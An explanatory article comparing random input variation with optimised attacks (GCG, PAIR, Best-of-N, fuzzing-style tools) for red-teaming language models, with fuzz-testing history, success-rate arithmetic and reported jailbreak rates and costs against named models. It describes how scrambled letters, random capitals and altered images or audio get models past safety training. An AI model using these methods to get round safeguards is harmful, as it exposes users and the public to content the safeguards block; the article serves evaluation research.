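# When random variation finds more safety failures in AI models than optimised attacks

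## What random testing and optimised attacks are

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. The term began in military war games and moved into cybersecurity before reaching AI. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or security background knew of it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In AI, red-teaming covers any deliberate attempt to make a model do what its developer tried to prevent, such as giving instructions for a crime or leaking a private document. Some teams test a model on its own, while others imitate real attacks on finished products, as Microsoft's testers describe in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025).

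In undirected random variation, the tester changes an input at random, regardless of how earlier attempts turned out. In an optimised attack, the tester, usually a program, uses feedback to choose the next input. The feedback may be a gradient, a numerical score, the text of a reply or a verdict on that reply. Feedback takes resources to obtain and can mislead, so a search that uses it does not necessarily find more failures than one without it.

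### Jailbreaks, judges and success rates

Most of the evidence on language models concerns jailbreaks, which *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) defines as inputs designed to circumvent a model's safety measures. In a jailbreak, the user is working against the developer's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from prompt injection, where an outsider plants text in something the model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user.

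A judge then decides whether the reply counts as a failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function that takes a request and a reply and returns 1 or 0. The judge can be a panel of people, a search for stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a second language model with a marking scheme. Sending one input and judging one reply counts as one attempt.

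Testers usually report an attack success rate, or ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading. It sounds like the share of attacks that work, but people report the share of requests for which at least one attack worked, which depends on how many attempts each request got. The notation ASR@N includes that number, and means the share of test requests for which at least one of N attempts produces a failure.

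In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, with their wording unchanged, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. Their language-model judge counted no failures when they sampled one reply per request, but counted failures on half of the requests when they sampled 100 replies for each. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, so the 50% figure depends on the judge's accuracy. A tester could have reported either figure as "the" attack success rate, even though the model and the wording were the same both times.

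### Where random testing came from

Random testing is decades older than language models. On a stormy night in the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was working from home over a telephone line, and noise on the line added stray characters to his commands. He expected the stray characters but was surprised that they crashed text editors and other standard programs. According to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a chapter from a textbook he co-wrote, he turned the puzzle into a class project, which three teams attempted and one succeeded in completing.

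The resulting study, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, appeared in a journal in 1990. Their program, fuzz, produced a stream of random characters, which they fed to 88 utilities. They varied the length of the stream (up to 100,000 characters for most programs) and whether it contained unprintable characters or the zero byte. A utility failed only if it crashed or hung, regardless of what it printed. They tested seven versions of UNIX, but only a single program on one of them. On the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities failed, including vi and emacs, then the most popular screen editors. The lowest rate was for an IBM version that had gone through commercial product testing.

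A bug found by random testing can start a directed search. In one case, a random string crashed the C shell, a command interpreter, on one type of machine. The researchers worked out why, then wrote a second string by hand that hung most versions of the shell.

Fuzzing now means testing software by running it on large numbers of automatically generated or mutated inputs. Results are unusually easy to check in classic fuzzing, because the only test is whether the program crashes. A compiler that printed unrelated text instead of a working program would still pass. Failures are harder to detect in language models, because harmful and harmless answers are both ordinary text, and someone has to read them to tell them apart.

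Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, found that the old method still exposed faults thirty years on. It crashed or hung 9 of 74 utilities on Linux (12%), 12 of 76 on MacOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%). The comparable figures had been 9% for Linux in 1995 and 7% for MacOS in 2006. The higher rates don't necessarily mean that software had got worse, because the list of utilities had changed and the new inputs were far larger. Nine utilities failed only on inputs bigger than any in the earlier studies. The paper also traced the faults to their origins and found that some were as recent as 2019, while others had been in the code since 1994.

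Neither study could tell how many bugs were left, and the 1990 paper says that it could not even estimate the number. Such an estimate would be a coverage claim, which is a statement about how much of a system's possible failure a test has found or ruled out. One way to make a coverage claim precise is to state the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input from a stated distribution causes a failure, given that testing so far has found none.

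### Methods in order of feedback

In resampling, the tester sends the same prompt again to get a new reply, without using any feedback. This can work because a language model normally draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws vary.

An augmentation is one random change to a prompt that leaves its meaning recognisable, such as altered capitalisation. Hughes and colleagues' Best-of-N method sends a newly augmented copy of the prompt each time and stops when the judge reports a failure. The judge's verdicts don't affect how the next copy is augmented, so stopping at a failure doesn't count as feedback here.

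A greybox fuzzing tool such as AFL starts with a set of sample inputs, called seeds. It picks one, mutates it, runs the program and records which parts of the code ran. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the tool adds it to the set. Over time this raises code coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests have executed. Greybox fuzzing is therefore not strictly undirected, even though each mutation may be random. However, its feedback shows only whether an input reached new code, not whether it came close to causing a failure.

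Score-guided random search does use such a hint. It makes a random change to the prompt and keeps it only if it improves a score, such as the probability that the model will begin its reply by complying. The tester therefore needs access to the model's probabilities or a separate scorer.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, needs the model's weights. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, append a string of tokens to a request and search for the string that makes a compliant opening most probable. In symbols, they minimise the loss

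L(x) = −log p(y | x),

where x is the whole prompt and y is the opening they want. Measuring the loss for every possible token at every position would take too long. Instead they compute a gradient, which estimates how much each swap would lower the loss, and use it to shortlist the most promising replacements at each position. They then draw a batch of swaps at random from the shortlist, measure the true loss for each, keep the best and start again.

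Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses a second language model instead of a gradient. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a set-up in which an attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies and a judge scores the exchange. If the judge finds no jailbreak, the prompt, reply and score go into the attacker's conversation, and the attacker uses them to write a new prompt. The standard configuration runs 30 of these conversations in parallel, each for at most three rounds, so a request gets at most 90 attempts. Each conversation opens with a prompt written before any feedback exists, so up to a third of those attempts don't depend on any other attempt.

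In PAIR, feedback influences the attacker model only until the conversation ends. Reinforcement learning makes the effect last by changing the model's weights. The attacker receives a reward based on how the target behaved, and training makes prompts like the successful ones more likely.

Human testers use the most feedback, and it is the least structured. A person reads the model's reply, forms a theory of why it refused, and may switch to a different approach. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with over 500 participants to represent this kind of attack. An optimised attack is adaptive when its designer knows the particular defence under test and tailors the attack to it.

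More feedback does not guarantee a better attack. Nasr and colleagues used gradients, but they call gradient methods for language models unreliable and generally recommend working on the text directly.

### Names that mislead

Random search proposes changes at random but does not choose at random which ones to keep. It is therefore an optimised attack, and Nasr and colleagues list it as an optimisation technique alongside gradient descent and reinforcement learning.

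Most language-model tools with "fuzz" in their names belong in the same group. The tool in *GPTFUZZER* (2023) mutates jailbreak templates and uses past results to choose which template to mutate next. When its developers made it take templates in turn instead and changed nothing else, the success rate of its best template fell from 60% to 29%. The tool in *PROMPTFUZZ* (2024) favours seeds that have succeeded often and seeds it has seldom tried. TriageFuzz, which Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) present in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, is more targeted still. It uses a separate open model to estimate which words in a prompt provoke refusal, and concentrates its mutations there.

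Confusion can also run the other way, because optimised attacks contain a good deal of chance. GCG tests a random batch at every step, and where the batch comes from matters. An older method, AutoPrompt, settles on one position in the string per step and tries replacements only there, while GCG spreads a batch of the same size over all positions. Against Vicuna, an open model, Zou and colleagues got the exact output they were aiming for in 88% of cases with GCG and in 25% with AutoPrompt. So the presence of randomness settles nothing about how to class a method. The test is whether the result of an earlier attempt changes what the tester sends next. (A stored list of jailbreaks that worked on older models falls outside both groups, since running through it involves no search.)

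### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the per-attempt success rate, the probability that one attempt on a given request produces a failure. A single attempt comes to nothing with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them come to nothing with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one produces a failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Per-attempt success rate | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
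|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A model that fails once in every 100 attempts on average will probably fail at least once if someone asks 100 times. When p is small, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−pN), which is why 63% appears in the table wherever N equals 1/p. A failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many attempts to find with the same probability.

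Chouldechova and colleagues apply this arithmetic to a published comparison. Huang and colleagues tested a method that resamples replies under many generation settings, and reported a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for GCG. But their method got 392 replies per request, any of which could count as a success, while GCG got only one. If p is 1%, 392 independent attempts produce at least one failure 98% of the time. The two success rates alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the gap comes from a better method or only from more tries.

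The formula assumes that p stays fixed and that attempts are independent. An optimised attack breaks both assumptions by design, because its search is meant to raise p over successive attempts. The formula can also mislead when p is averaged across requests. If half the requests in a test have a p of 2% and the other half can never fail, the average p is 1%. The formula then gives an ASR@100 of 63%, but the actual figure is 43%, and further attempts can never raise it above 50%.

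### What "more failures" can mean

Researchers most often compare methods by the number of attempts. On Vicuna, Chao and colleagues report 10 queries per success for PAIR and 256,000 for GCG. Their count excludes the computation used by PAIR's attacker model and judge, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that equal numbers of replies may not mean equal computation. Researchers can compare computation by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), a measure that does not depend on the hardware. An optimisation step may use many times more FLOPs than a random change to a prompt.

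The methods also differ in how much human effort they need. A random augmenter takes little time to write, whereas existing automated attacks need extensive tuning and an adaptive attack needs someone who understands the defence.

Another measure is the number of distinct kinds of failure a method finds. A method that triggers the same weakness a thousand times has a high success rate but has found only one kind of failure. In the 1990 UNIX study, the utilities diction and style both called a third, deroff, and gave it raw input, so a single fault in deroff could make all three programs fail.

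Which of two attacks does better can depend on the test settings as well as the attacks themselves. Nguyen and colleagues compared a fixed fictional template with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. On Vicuna, the rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 replies and the template had one. It trailed by 50 points when both were limited to five replies and the rewriting attack was cut from five separate searches to one. Because the reply limits and the number of searches changed together, the experiment can't show which change caused the reversal.

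A comparison of undirected random variation with an optimised attack therefore has to specify the system, the judge and the budget, measured in attempts, FLOPs or hours of human work. It should test which method finds more failures, and whether the answer changes when counting kinds of failure instead of instances.

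## The case for random testing in software

Software engineers disagreed about random testing long before anyone applied it to AI. In a 1978 book, Thayer and colleagues recommended it for the final testing of a program. In a 1979 textbook, Myers called it probably the poorest way to design tests. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace a long debate back to the disagreement between these two books. Defenders of random testing argued that a well-chosen test is often only slightly better than a random one and costs more, so a fixed budget may go further on random tests.

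The rival method was partition testing, in which the tester divides all possible inputs into classes, called subdomains, and runs at least one test from each. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) uses the example of a program that reads three side lengths and names the type of triangle they form. A tester might have one subdomain for equilateral triangles, another for isosceles ones, and so on. In other versions, each subdomain contains the inputs that follow one path through the code, or that use one feature in the specification.

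Ideally every subdomain would be homogeneous, meaning that either all of its inputs make the program fail or none do. One test per subdomain would then be enough. Real subdomains are usually mixed, so a test can pass even though other inputs in the same subdomain would make the program fail.

In partition testing, the tester draws up the subdomains in advance and learns nothing from earlier attempts, so it is not an optimised attack. But both methods raise the question of whether information about the target is worth the effort of getting it.

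### How small the advantage was

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared the two methods by simulation. Suppose there are K subdomains, a random input lands in subdomain i with probability p_i, and inputs there fail at a rate θ_i. The overall failure rate θ is the sum of the products p_iθ_i. The probability that n random tests find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)^n,

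which is the formula for repeated attempts again. With one test in each subdomain, the probability for partition testing is

1 − (1 − θ_1)(1 − θ_2)…(1 − θ_K).

Setting n equal to K gives both methods the same number of tests.

According to Hamlet and Taylor, Duran and Ntafos chose the p_i at random and made the subdomains nearly homogeneous. Each subdomain had a 2% chance of being one where the program failed on more than 98% of inputs. Otherwise, the program failed on fewer than 4.9% of them. Random and partition testing performed almost equally well with 25 subdomains and with 50, even though these settings should have favoured partition testing. In one case, 32 random tests matched the average performance of 25 partition tests, so partition testing was worth using only if each test took less than 28% more effort than a random one.

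Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they looked for conditions that would overturn it. In their first, simple model, a random input is equally likely to land in any subdomain, and all the failures are in one subdomain. With ten subdomains and an overall failure rate (θ) of 1%, random testing was 96% as likely as partition testing to find a failure. The gap was widest when the number of subdomains was close to 1/θ. In the worst case for random testing, one of 1,000 subdomains fails on every input, so 1,000 partition tests are certain to find the failure, while 1,000 random tests find it with a probability of 63%.

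They then varied the settings Duran and Ntafos had used, including the number of subdomains, the number of tests in each and the proportion that failed. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Making the subdomains more homogeneous, which was supposed to be the purpose of partitioning, made little difference.

Partition testing did better when Hamlet and Taylor made the failing subdomains smaller, so that random inputs seldom landed in them. At one setting, it had a 71% chance of finding a failure, against 48% for random testing. In another experiment, they kept the overall failure rate low and used one subdomain that random inputs usually reached and 24 hidden ones that random inputs rarely reached. Partition testing was clearly better if each hidden subdomain had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input. When they cut that chance to 0.1%, so that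 fewer hidden subdomains contained faults, random testing was better.

They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only by testing more heavily where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that gives some reason for worry, such as routines that were written by the least experienced programmer, have failed before or were changed late in the project.

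Hamlet and Taylor valued random testing as a standard of comparison, because its results have a clear statistical meaning. If about 4.6 million inputs drawn from normal use all succeed, the tester can be 99% confident that the program fails less than once in a million uses. A partition test with one success in each of 100 subdomains supports high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25, however well the tester chose them. Hamlet and Taylor did not recommend random testing for general use, because it needs far more tests than people can check by hand and most programs lack an automatic check for correct output.

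### Partitions have to match the faults

Weyuker and Jeng (1991) replaced simulation with a formal analysis in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*. As Chen and colleagues explain it, a partition's value depends on how well it groups failing inputs together. If most inputs in one subdomain fail, a single test there will probably find a failure. If the failing inputs are spread thinly through subdomains that get few tests, partition testing can be many times worse than random testing.

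Running the same number of tests in every subdomain can be much less likely to find a failure than random testing. Suppose a tester divides a program's inputs into 100 subdomains and runs one test in each. One subdomain holds 90% of all inputs and all of the failures, and 1% of its inputs fail. Only one of the 100 tests runs there and the other 99 cannot find a failure, so the chance of finding one is 1%. If the tester instead drew 100 tests at random from all inputs, about 90 would fall in that subdomain, and the chance of finding at least one failure would be about 60%.

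Partition testing has a guarantee if all the subdomains are the same size and get the same number of tests. It then does at least as well as random testing, wherever the faults are. With one test in each subdomain, the proof takes only a few lines. The overall failure rate θ is the plain average of the θ_i, and the product of several non-negative numbers is never larger than their average multiplied by itself the same number of times. So

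(1 − θ_1)(1 − θ_2)…(1 − θ_K) ≤ (1 − θ)^K,

and partition testing is no more likely than random testing to miss every failure.

Chen and Yu later extended the guarantee to subdomains of different sizes, provided that each gets tests in proportion to its size. They also proved that no other allocation is safe for every program. However, Chen and colleagues report only a small gain in an experiment on published programs with planted errors, where the most refined version of this strategy improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at most.

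*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (Nair et al., 1998) argues that partition testing is useful and that some of the earlier conclusions about its inefficiency are wrong. The formal results are consistent with that view, since a tester with good information about the faults can do much better than random testing, but they give little support to dividing up the inputs without such information.

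### Putting a price on the analysis

The comparisons so far mostly gave both methods the same number of tests. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, gave them the same amount of time instead. Their model divides a program's inputs into k error-based partitions. Within a partition, either every input reveals the same error or no input reveals any, so one test is enough to check the whole partition. They call a partition "discovered" once a test has used an input from it. A tester reaches confidence x when the discovered partitions contain a share x of all inputs. This confidence measures coverage, unlike the statistical confidence in Hamlet and Taylor's example.

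The random tester, R, draws each input uniformly from the whole input space and spends one unit of time per test. It can test the same partition many times and miss others. The systematic tester, S0, has a perfect map of the partitions but no information about which ones fail. It picks each test's partition at random from those it has not yet tried. Making the map requires analysis, so each test takes c units of time, which, like R's one unit, includes running the test and checking the result.

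S0 is better than any real tool of its kind. After ck units of time, it has tested every partition and has either found every error or proved the program correct. Real tools identify partitions imperfectly, so they test some twice and miss others. Böhme and Paul therefore made the comparison hard for random testing. If R beats S0, it should also beat a real tool that picks partitions in the same way at the same cost.

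S0's coverage grows linearly, with an expected value of n/(ck) after n units of time. R's coverage grows fast at first, then slows as more of its tests land in partitions it has already discovered. With 100 partitions of equal size and c = 2, R has covered 55% of the inputs after 80 units of time and S0 has covered 40%. Both reach 80% at 160 units, and S0 leads from then on.

Böhme and Paul prove that, for any program, R reaches confidence x sooner on average if

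c > 1/(ex − ex²),

where e is about 2.718. They use calculus, but a shorter argument gives the same bound. Let p_i now be the share of inputs in partition i. After n random tests, the expected share of inputs still undiscovered is the sum of the terms p_i(1 − p_i)^n. Each term is at most p_i e^(−np_i), which is never more than 1/(en) for any value of p_i. With k partitions, the undiscovered share is therefore at most k/(en), so R reaches confidence x by time k/(e(1 − x)) at the latest. S0 needs xkc units of time. R is faster if xkc is greater than k/(e(1 − x)), and dividing both sides by xk gives the bound.

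For x = 90%, the bound is 1/(2.718 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test has to take less than about 41 milliseconds, or random testing will reach 90% first. The table gives the bound for other values of x, along with the exact break-even ratio of test times, −ln(1 − x)/x, for many partitions of equal size.

| Confidence x | Bound on c for any program | Break-even c, equal partitions |
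|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 37 | 4.7 |
| 99.99% | about 3,700 | 9.2 |

The bound has to hold even for the programs least suited to random testing, so random testing often wins even when a systematic test takes much less time than the bound. For example, at 99% confidence and with equal partitions, a systematic test that takes five times as long as a random one is already too slow to beat random testing.

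The bound doesn't depend on the number of partitions, k, so it is the same for a small program and a very large one. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, the 2014 conference version of Böhme and Paul's work, concludes that if the time needed for analysis keeps rising with the size of the program, random testing will be more efficient beyond some size.

### When the failing regions are tiny

Covering most of the inputs is not the same as finding errors, because the errors may be in the part that remains. Böhme and Paul therefore derive a separate bound for a tester who wants to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time T. Let z be the number of errors, each with its own partition, and let q be the share of inputs in the smallest failing partition. In time T, S0 finds zT/(ck) errors on average, until it has covered every partition. R finds at least z(1 − (1 − q)^T). For S0 to find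 as many errors as R, its cost must satisfy

c ≤ (T/k) × 1/(1 − (1 − q)^T).

Unlike the bound for confidence, this bound depends on the program, and q can change the result completely. Suppose a program has 1,000 partitions, 20 of which fail, and there is time for 10,000 random tests. If all the partitions are the same size, R will almost certainly find every error, and S0 can match it only if c is 10 or less. If each failing partition instead contains only one-millionth of the inputs, R has about a 1% chance of finding any given error and would find 0.2 errors on average. S0 could then take about 1,000 times as long per test as R and still find as many. At c = 5, S0 would find all 20 errors in half the available time.

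Böhme and Paul ran 24,000 simulations to see how the bounds compare with actual performance. They used 1,000 partitions and four distributions of partition size, ranging from all equal to a few huge partitions and many tiny ones. Smaller partitions were more likely to contain errors. They tested R, S0 and a hybrid that starts with random testing and later switches to systematic testing.

Random testing did better at establishing confidence in the simulations than the bound suggests. Under all four distributions, S0 lost its advantage at x = 99% if each test took more than 7 times as long as one of R's, although the bound allows about 37 times. But random testing did very badly at finding errors under the most uneven distribution, where most partitions each held less than a millionth of the inputs. R found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests, and S0 could take 100 times as long per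 test and still find as many.

Random testing can look very good or very bad on the same program, depending on what the tester wants. It quickly covers the inputs that make up most of the space, but it is poor at finding an error that only a few inputs trigger, such as a fault in code that runs only when a variable equals 780,234.

### Many targets at once

Arcuri, Iqbal and Briand make a different argument in *Random Testing* (2012), based on how well random testing scales with the number of targets. A target can be a branch in the code or anything else a test is meant to reach. According to Böhme and Paul's summary of the result, as the number of targets increases, random testing scales better than a directed method that pursues one target at a time and moves on only after reaching it. Random testing searches for every target in parallel, since any test might hit any of them.

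Suppose each random test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting any given target, and no test hits two. With 100 targets, hitting them all takes about 5,200 random tests on average. With 1,000 targets, it takes about 7,500, because most tests hit a new target while many remain. A directed method that needs 50 tests per target takes 5,000 tests for 100 targets, slightly fewer than random testing. But it takes 50,000 tests for 1,000 targets, almost seven times as many as random testing.

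Random testing's advantage over directed testing depends on having many targets that random tests can plausibly reach. If a random test has a 1 in a billion chance of hitting one of the targets, a tester who wants to reach all of them will spend nearly all the time waiting for that one. The advantage also shrinks if the directed method records targets it hits by accident, as greybox fuzzers do.

By 2012 random testing had a much better reputation than Myers had given it. *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing* (Furia, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) notes that researchers once dismissed it as ineffective, but that tools using it were now finding faults in released software.

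### What carries over to language models

Böhme and Paul assume that errors are deterministic, so an input that fails once always fails. A language model that samples its replies can fail on a prompt in one run and pass in the next, as the resampling test by Nguyen and colleagues showed. One safe reply therefore doesn't show that a prompt is safe, let alone the whole partition it belongs to.

For programs whose behaviour depends on timing, Böhme and Paul suggest getting round this by treating the timing as part of the input. The equivalent for a language model would be to treat the random numbers used in sampling as part of the prompt. Each combination of prompt and random numbers then either fails or doesn't, so the mathematics holds again. But S0 would need a map showing which random numbers lead to a failure on which prompts, and no known analysis of a prompt could provide one. If the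 map covers only prompts, and a bad prompt fails on a fraction f of replies, then one pass through all the partitions finds only a fraction f of the errors on average. S0 has to repeat its tests, and so loses the advantage that made it ideal. Random testing also becomes slower, because each test of a bad prompt produces a failure only a fraction f of the time.

The older results transfer better to language models. Hamlet and Taylor's formulas use failure rates, so they work whether a test fails because of the input or because of chance in the reply, as long as the tests are independent. Their finding that blind partitioning gains little can therefore apply to these models, and so can the guarantee for equal subdomains, if "equal" means equally likely to come up in random testing.

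The assumption of uniform sampling also fails. Böhme and Paul concede that probably no existing random test generator draws uniformly from all possible inputs, and nobody would want one for language models, because almost every random string of tokens is gibberish. Random augmentations stay close to a meaningful request, so they sample only a tiny neighbourhood of the input space.

The argument for the confidence bound works for any fixed distribution of tests, not only a uniform one, if p_i is the probability that the generator produces an input in partition i. But 90% confidence then refers to 90% of what the generator produces, which might leave out whole kinds of attack. If a model fails only when the request is in another language, a generator that only changes capital letters won't find the failure, no matter how many tests it runs.

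The value of c includes the time it takes to get and judge a reply, as well as to write the prompt. Suppose a random prompt takes 10 milliseconds to write and an optimised one takes 410. The optimised prompt takes 41 times as long to write, but if the model's reply and the judge's verdict take two seconds in either case, the whole attempt takes only 1.2 times as long. Random prompts then lose most of their speed advantage. The ratio stays high for attacks that do a lot of computation before each attempt, such as GCG.

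The most important limit, for software and language models alike, is that Böhme and Paul's bounds don't cover a search guided by feedback. S0 knows all the partitions but chooses among them without knowing which ones fail, whereas an optimised attack uses feedback to try to move towards those that do. If that feedback is good enough, the attack could be worthwhile even when each test takes far more than 4.1 times the effort of a random one. Hamlet and Taylor had already identified this exception when they found that partition testing is worthwhile if the tester has a good idea of where the failures are. The software results therefore make a strong case against spending effort on information that only divides up the input space, but they leave open whether the feedback in an optimised attack is good enough to justify the extra effort.

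## The case for random variation in language models

Anyone who can send text to a language model can test it with random variation. The tester needs some requests that the model should refuse, a short program that alters text at random and a way to judge the replies. The method works without the model's weights or token probabilities, a second model to write prompts, or a theory of why the model refuses. The main reason to take its results seriously is that if random alterations get past a model's safety training, a person with no skill and very little money can too.

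Two studies from late 2024 provide most of the evidence. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, and results on current systems are more mixed.

### Twenty-five random alterations

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, tested 17 models on the 450 requests in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark covering 45 classes of unsafe request. They altered each request 25 times, using six kinds of augmentation. Three kinds inserted a single random string before, after or somewhere inside the request. The other three edited, inserted or deleted characters at scattered positions. Each alteration was 5% of the request's length, or 10 characters in a request of 200.

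The main experiments used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The same prompt then gets the same reply every time, so any gain must come from the alterations rather than from resampling.

The judge was a language model fine-tuned for the benchmark. With 25 replies per request, it had 25 chances to make a mistake, so three of the researchers labelled 1,220 sets of replies by hand. When a set from edited prompts contained no real success, the judge still reported at least one about 20% of the time. If its errors were independent, misclassifying about 0.9% of replies would be enough to produce that rate. For each kind of augmentation, the researchers chose the threshold that best balanced false alarms against misses. A request with edited characters counted as broken only if the judge flagged at least three of the 25 replies, which cut false alarms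 to about 5%. A request with inserted or deleted characters needed at least two.

Even with these thresholds, the best kind of augmentation raised the success rate by about 11 to 21 percentage points on the safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models. Llama 3 8B complied with 24% of the unaltered requests, and with 40% when Vega and colleagues deleted characters. Phi 3 Small went from 17% to 38%. The gain was smaller for GPT-4o, which complied with 35% of the unaltered requests. Deletion added 9 points, and no other kind of augmentation added more than about 5.

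These gains took little time. On Llama 2 7B, an attempt took 0.14 seconds on average, including the model's reply, so 25 attempts on one request took about 3.5 seconds.

### Why altered characters beat added strings

Scattered changes did better on average than inserted strings on all eight models that Vega and colleagues compared most closely. The gap was widest on Phi 3 Small, where scattered changes added 20 points and inserted strings added 7.

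Scattered changes probably work better than inserted strings because they disrupt more of the request's tokens. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelt one usually has to be split into several unusual pieces. Ten scattered changes can break up ten words, while a ten-character string at the end of a request leaves the request's own tokens almost untouched, so the model can ignore the string and refuse as usual. When Vega and colleagues increased the size of the alterations from 5% to 10%, the gains from scattered changes tended to grow, while those from inserted strings hardly changed.

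The gap between scattered changes and inserted strings was small on Mistral and Zephyr, but on Vicuna 7B scattered changes added nearly twice as much. None of the three models had explicit safety training, so the small gap on two of them is only weak evidence that such training teaches a model to ignore inserted strings in particular.

### The comparison with PAIR and DeepInception

Vega and colleagues also ran PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the prompt in response to the target model's replies. They gave it 27 attempts per request, in nine conversations of three rounds. PAIR succeeded on at least 97% of the requests for each of the eight models. The best random augmentation succeeded on between 33% and 99%, depending on the model.

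The optimised attack did much better here, but the comparison overstates its advantage for two reasons. A single flagged reply counted as a success for both methods, and nobody checked PAIR's successes by hand. PAIR also tends to soften the request. In one example, the original request was for an insulting reply to a parent's post about a child's ballet performance. PAIR changed it to a request for tactful criticism from a ballet reviewer, and the judge counted the polite review as a success. A random alteration keeps the original request, so a reply that complies is more likely to contain what the attacker asked for.

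PAIR also took 0.59 seconds per attempt, about four times as long as random augmentation. In the time PAIR took to make 27 attempts, a random tester could have made about 114. Vega and colleagues did not compare the two methods over equal time, so their results don't show how much of the gap the extra attempts would have closed.

The other method compared with random augmentation was DeepInception, a template that asks the model to write a story with further stories nested inside it. Vega and colleagues picked the setting, the number of characters and the number of layers at random for each of 25 attempts. No attempt depended on an earlier one, so this was also undirected random variation, but it was built around a human idea. On Llama 2 7B, DeepInception added 66 points and the best random augmentation added 25. On Llama 3.1 8B, DeepInception added only 8, compared with 19 for random augmentation.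 The template dates from 2023, so the developers of Llama 3.1 may have trained it to resist the template.

### Up to 10,000 attempts

Hughes and colleagues took the same approach much further. Their Best-of-N method combined three alterations (scrambled letters within words, random capitals and occasional changed characters) and sent up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests. They sampled replies at temperature 1, used GPT-4o to judge them and then read every reply it flagged. A single attempt with the unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

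| Model | ASR@100 | Cost | ASR@10,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | $13 | 92% | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | $3 | 95% | $321 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $9 | 89% | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | $14 | 78% | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | $22 | 64% | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | $34 | 50% | $3,428 |

The costs cover fees for the target model and the judge, but not the time people spent reading flagged replies. For the cheaper targets, the judge accounted for about 95% of the bill, which an attacker who wanted an answer to one particular request could avoid by reading the replies themselves. With 100 attempts, a method that used no feedback got one of the leading models of 2024 to comply with about half of the requests for several dollars.

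The method also adapts easily to other kinds of input. Hughes and colleagues wrote requests as text inside images and varied the font, colour, size and position. After 7,200 attempts, GPT-4o had complied with 56% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 33%. For spoken requests, they varied features such as speed, pitch and background noise, and succeeded with 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 71% on GPT-4o's voice interface. They also tried many other attacks on the audio models, most of which failed. Testers can nearly always find something to vary in a new kind of input, even when they may have no optimised attack that works on it.

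### Variation or just repetition?

Resampling finds failures too, so a high success rate after thousands of altered prompts doesn't prove that the alterations helped. The two studies seem to contradict each other on this point.

Hughes and colleagues drew 500 replies per request at temperature 1, with and without alterations, from Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Plain resampling succeeded on only about 2.5% of the requests on one model, 7% on another and 19% on the third. The alterations raised the success rate by a factor of 3.5 on two of the models and 22 on the other. The factor of 22 is given in the text for GPT-4o, with a success rate of 56%, but the cost table lists 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude at 500 attempts. The two names are therefore probably swapped, and the factor of 22 probably belongs to Claude.

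Vega and colleagues compared 25 replies to the unaltered request with one reply to each of 25 altered versions, all at temperature 1. Averaged over the six kinds of augmentation, the success rate was lower with altered requests on seven of the eight models, by as much as 22 points on Vicuna 7B. It was almost the same on the eighth, Llama 2 7B.

Part of the conflict comes from how Vega and colleagues counted successes. They kept the thresholds from the human study, which required one flagged reply for resampling but two or three for most kinds of altered prompt. They also report results using a threshold of one flagged reply for every method. The table gives the average change for the three kinds of augmentation that scatter their edits.

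| Model | Resampling alone | Change with separate thresholds | Change with one flagged reply enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26% | +4 | +15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | −13 | −6 |
| Phi 3 Small | 40% | +4 | +20 |
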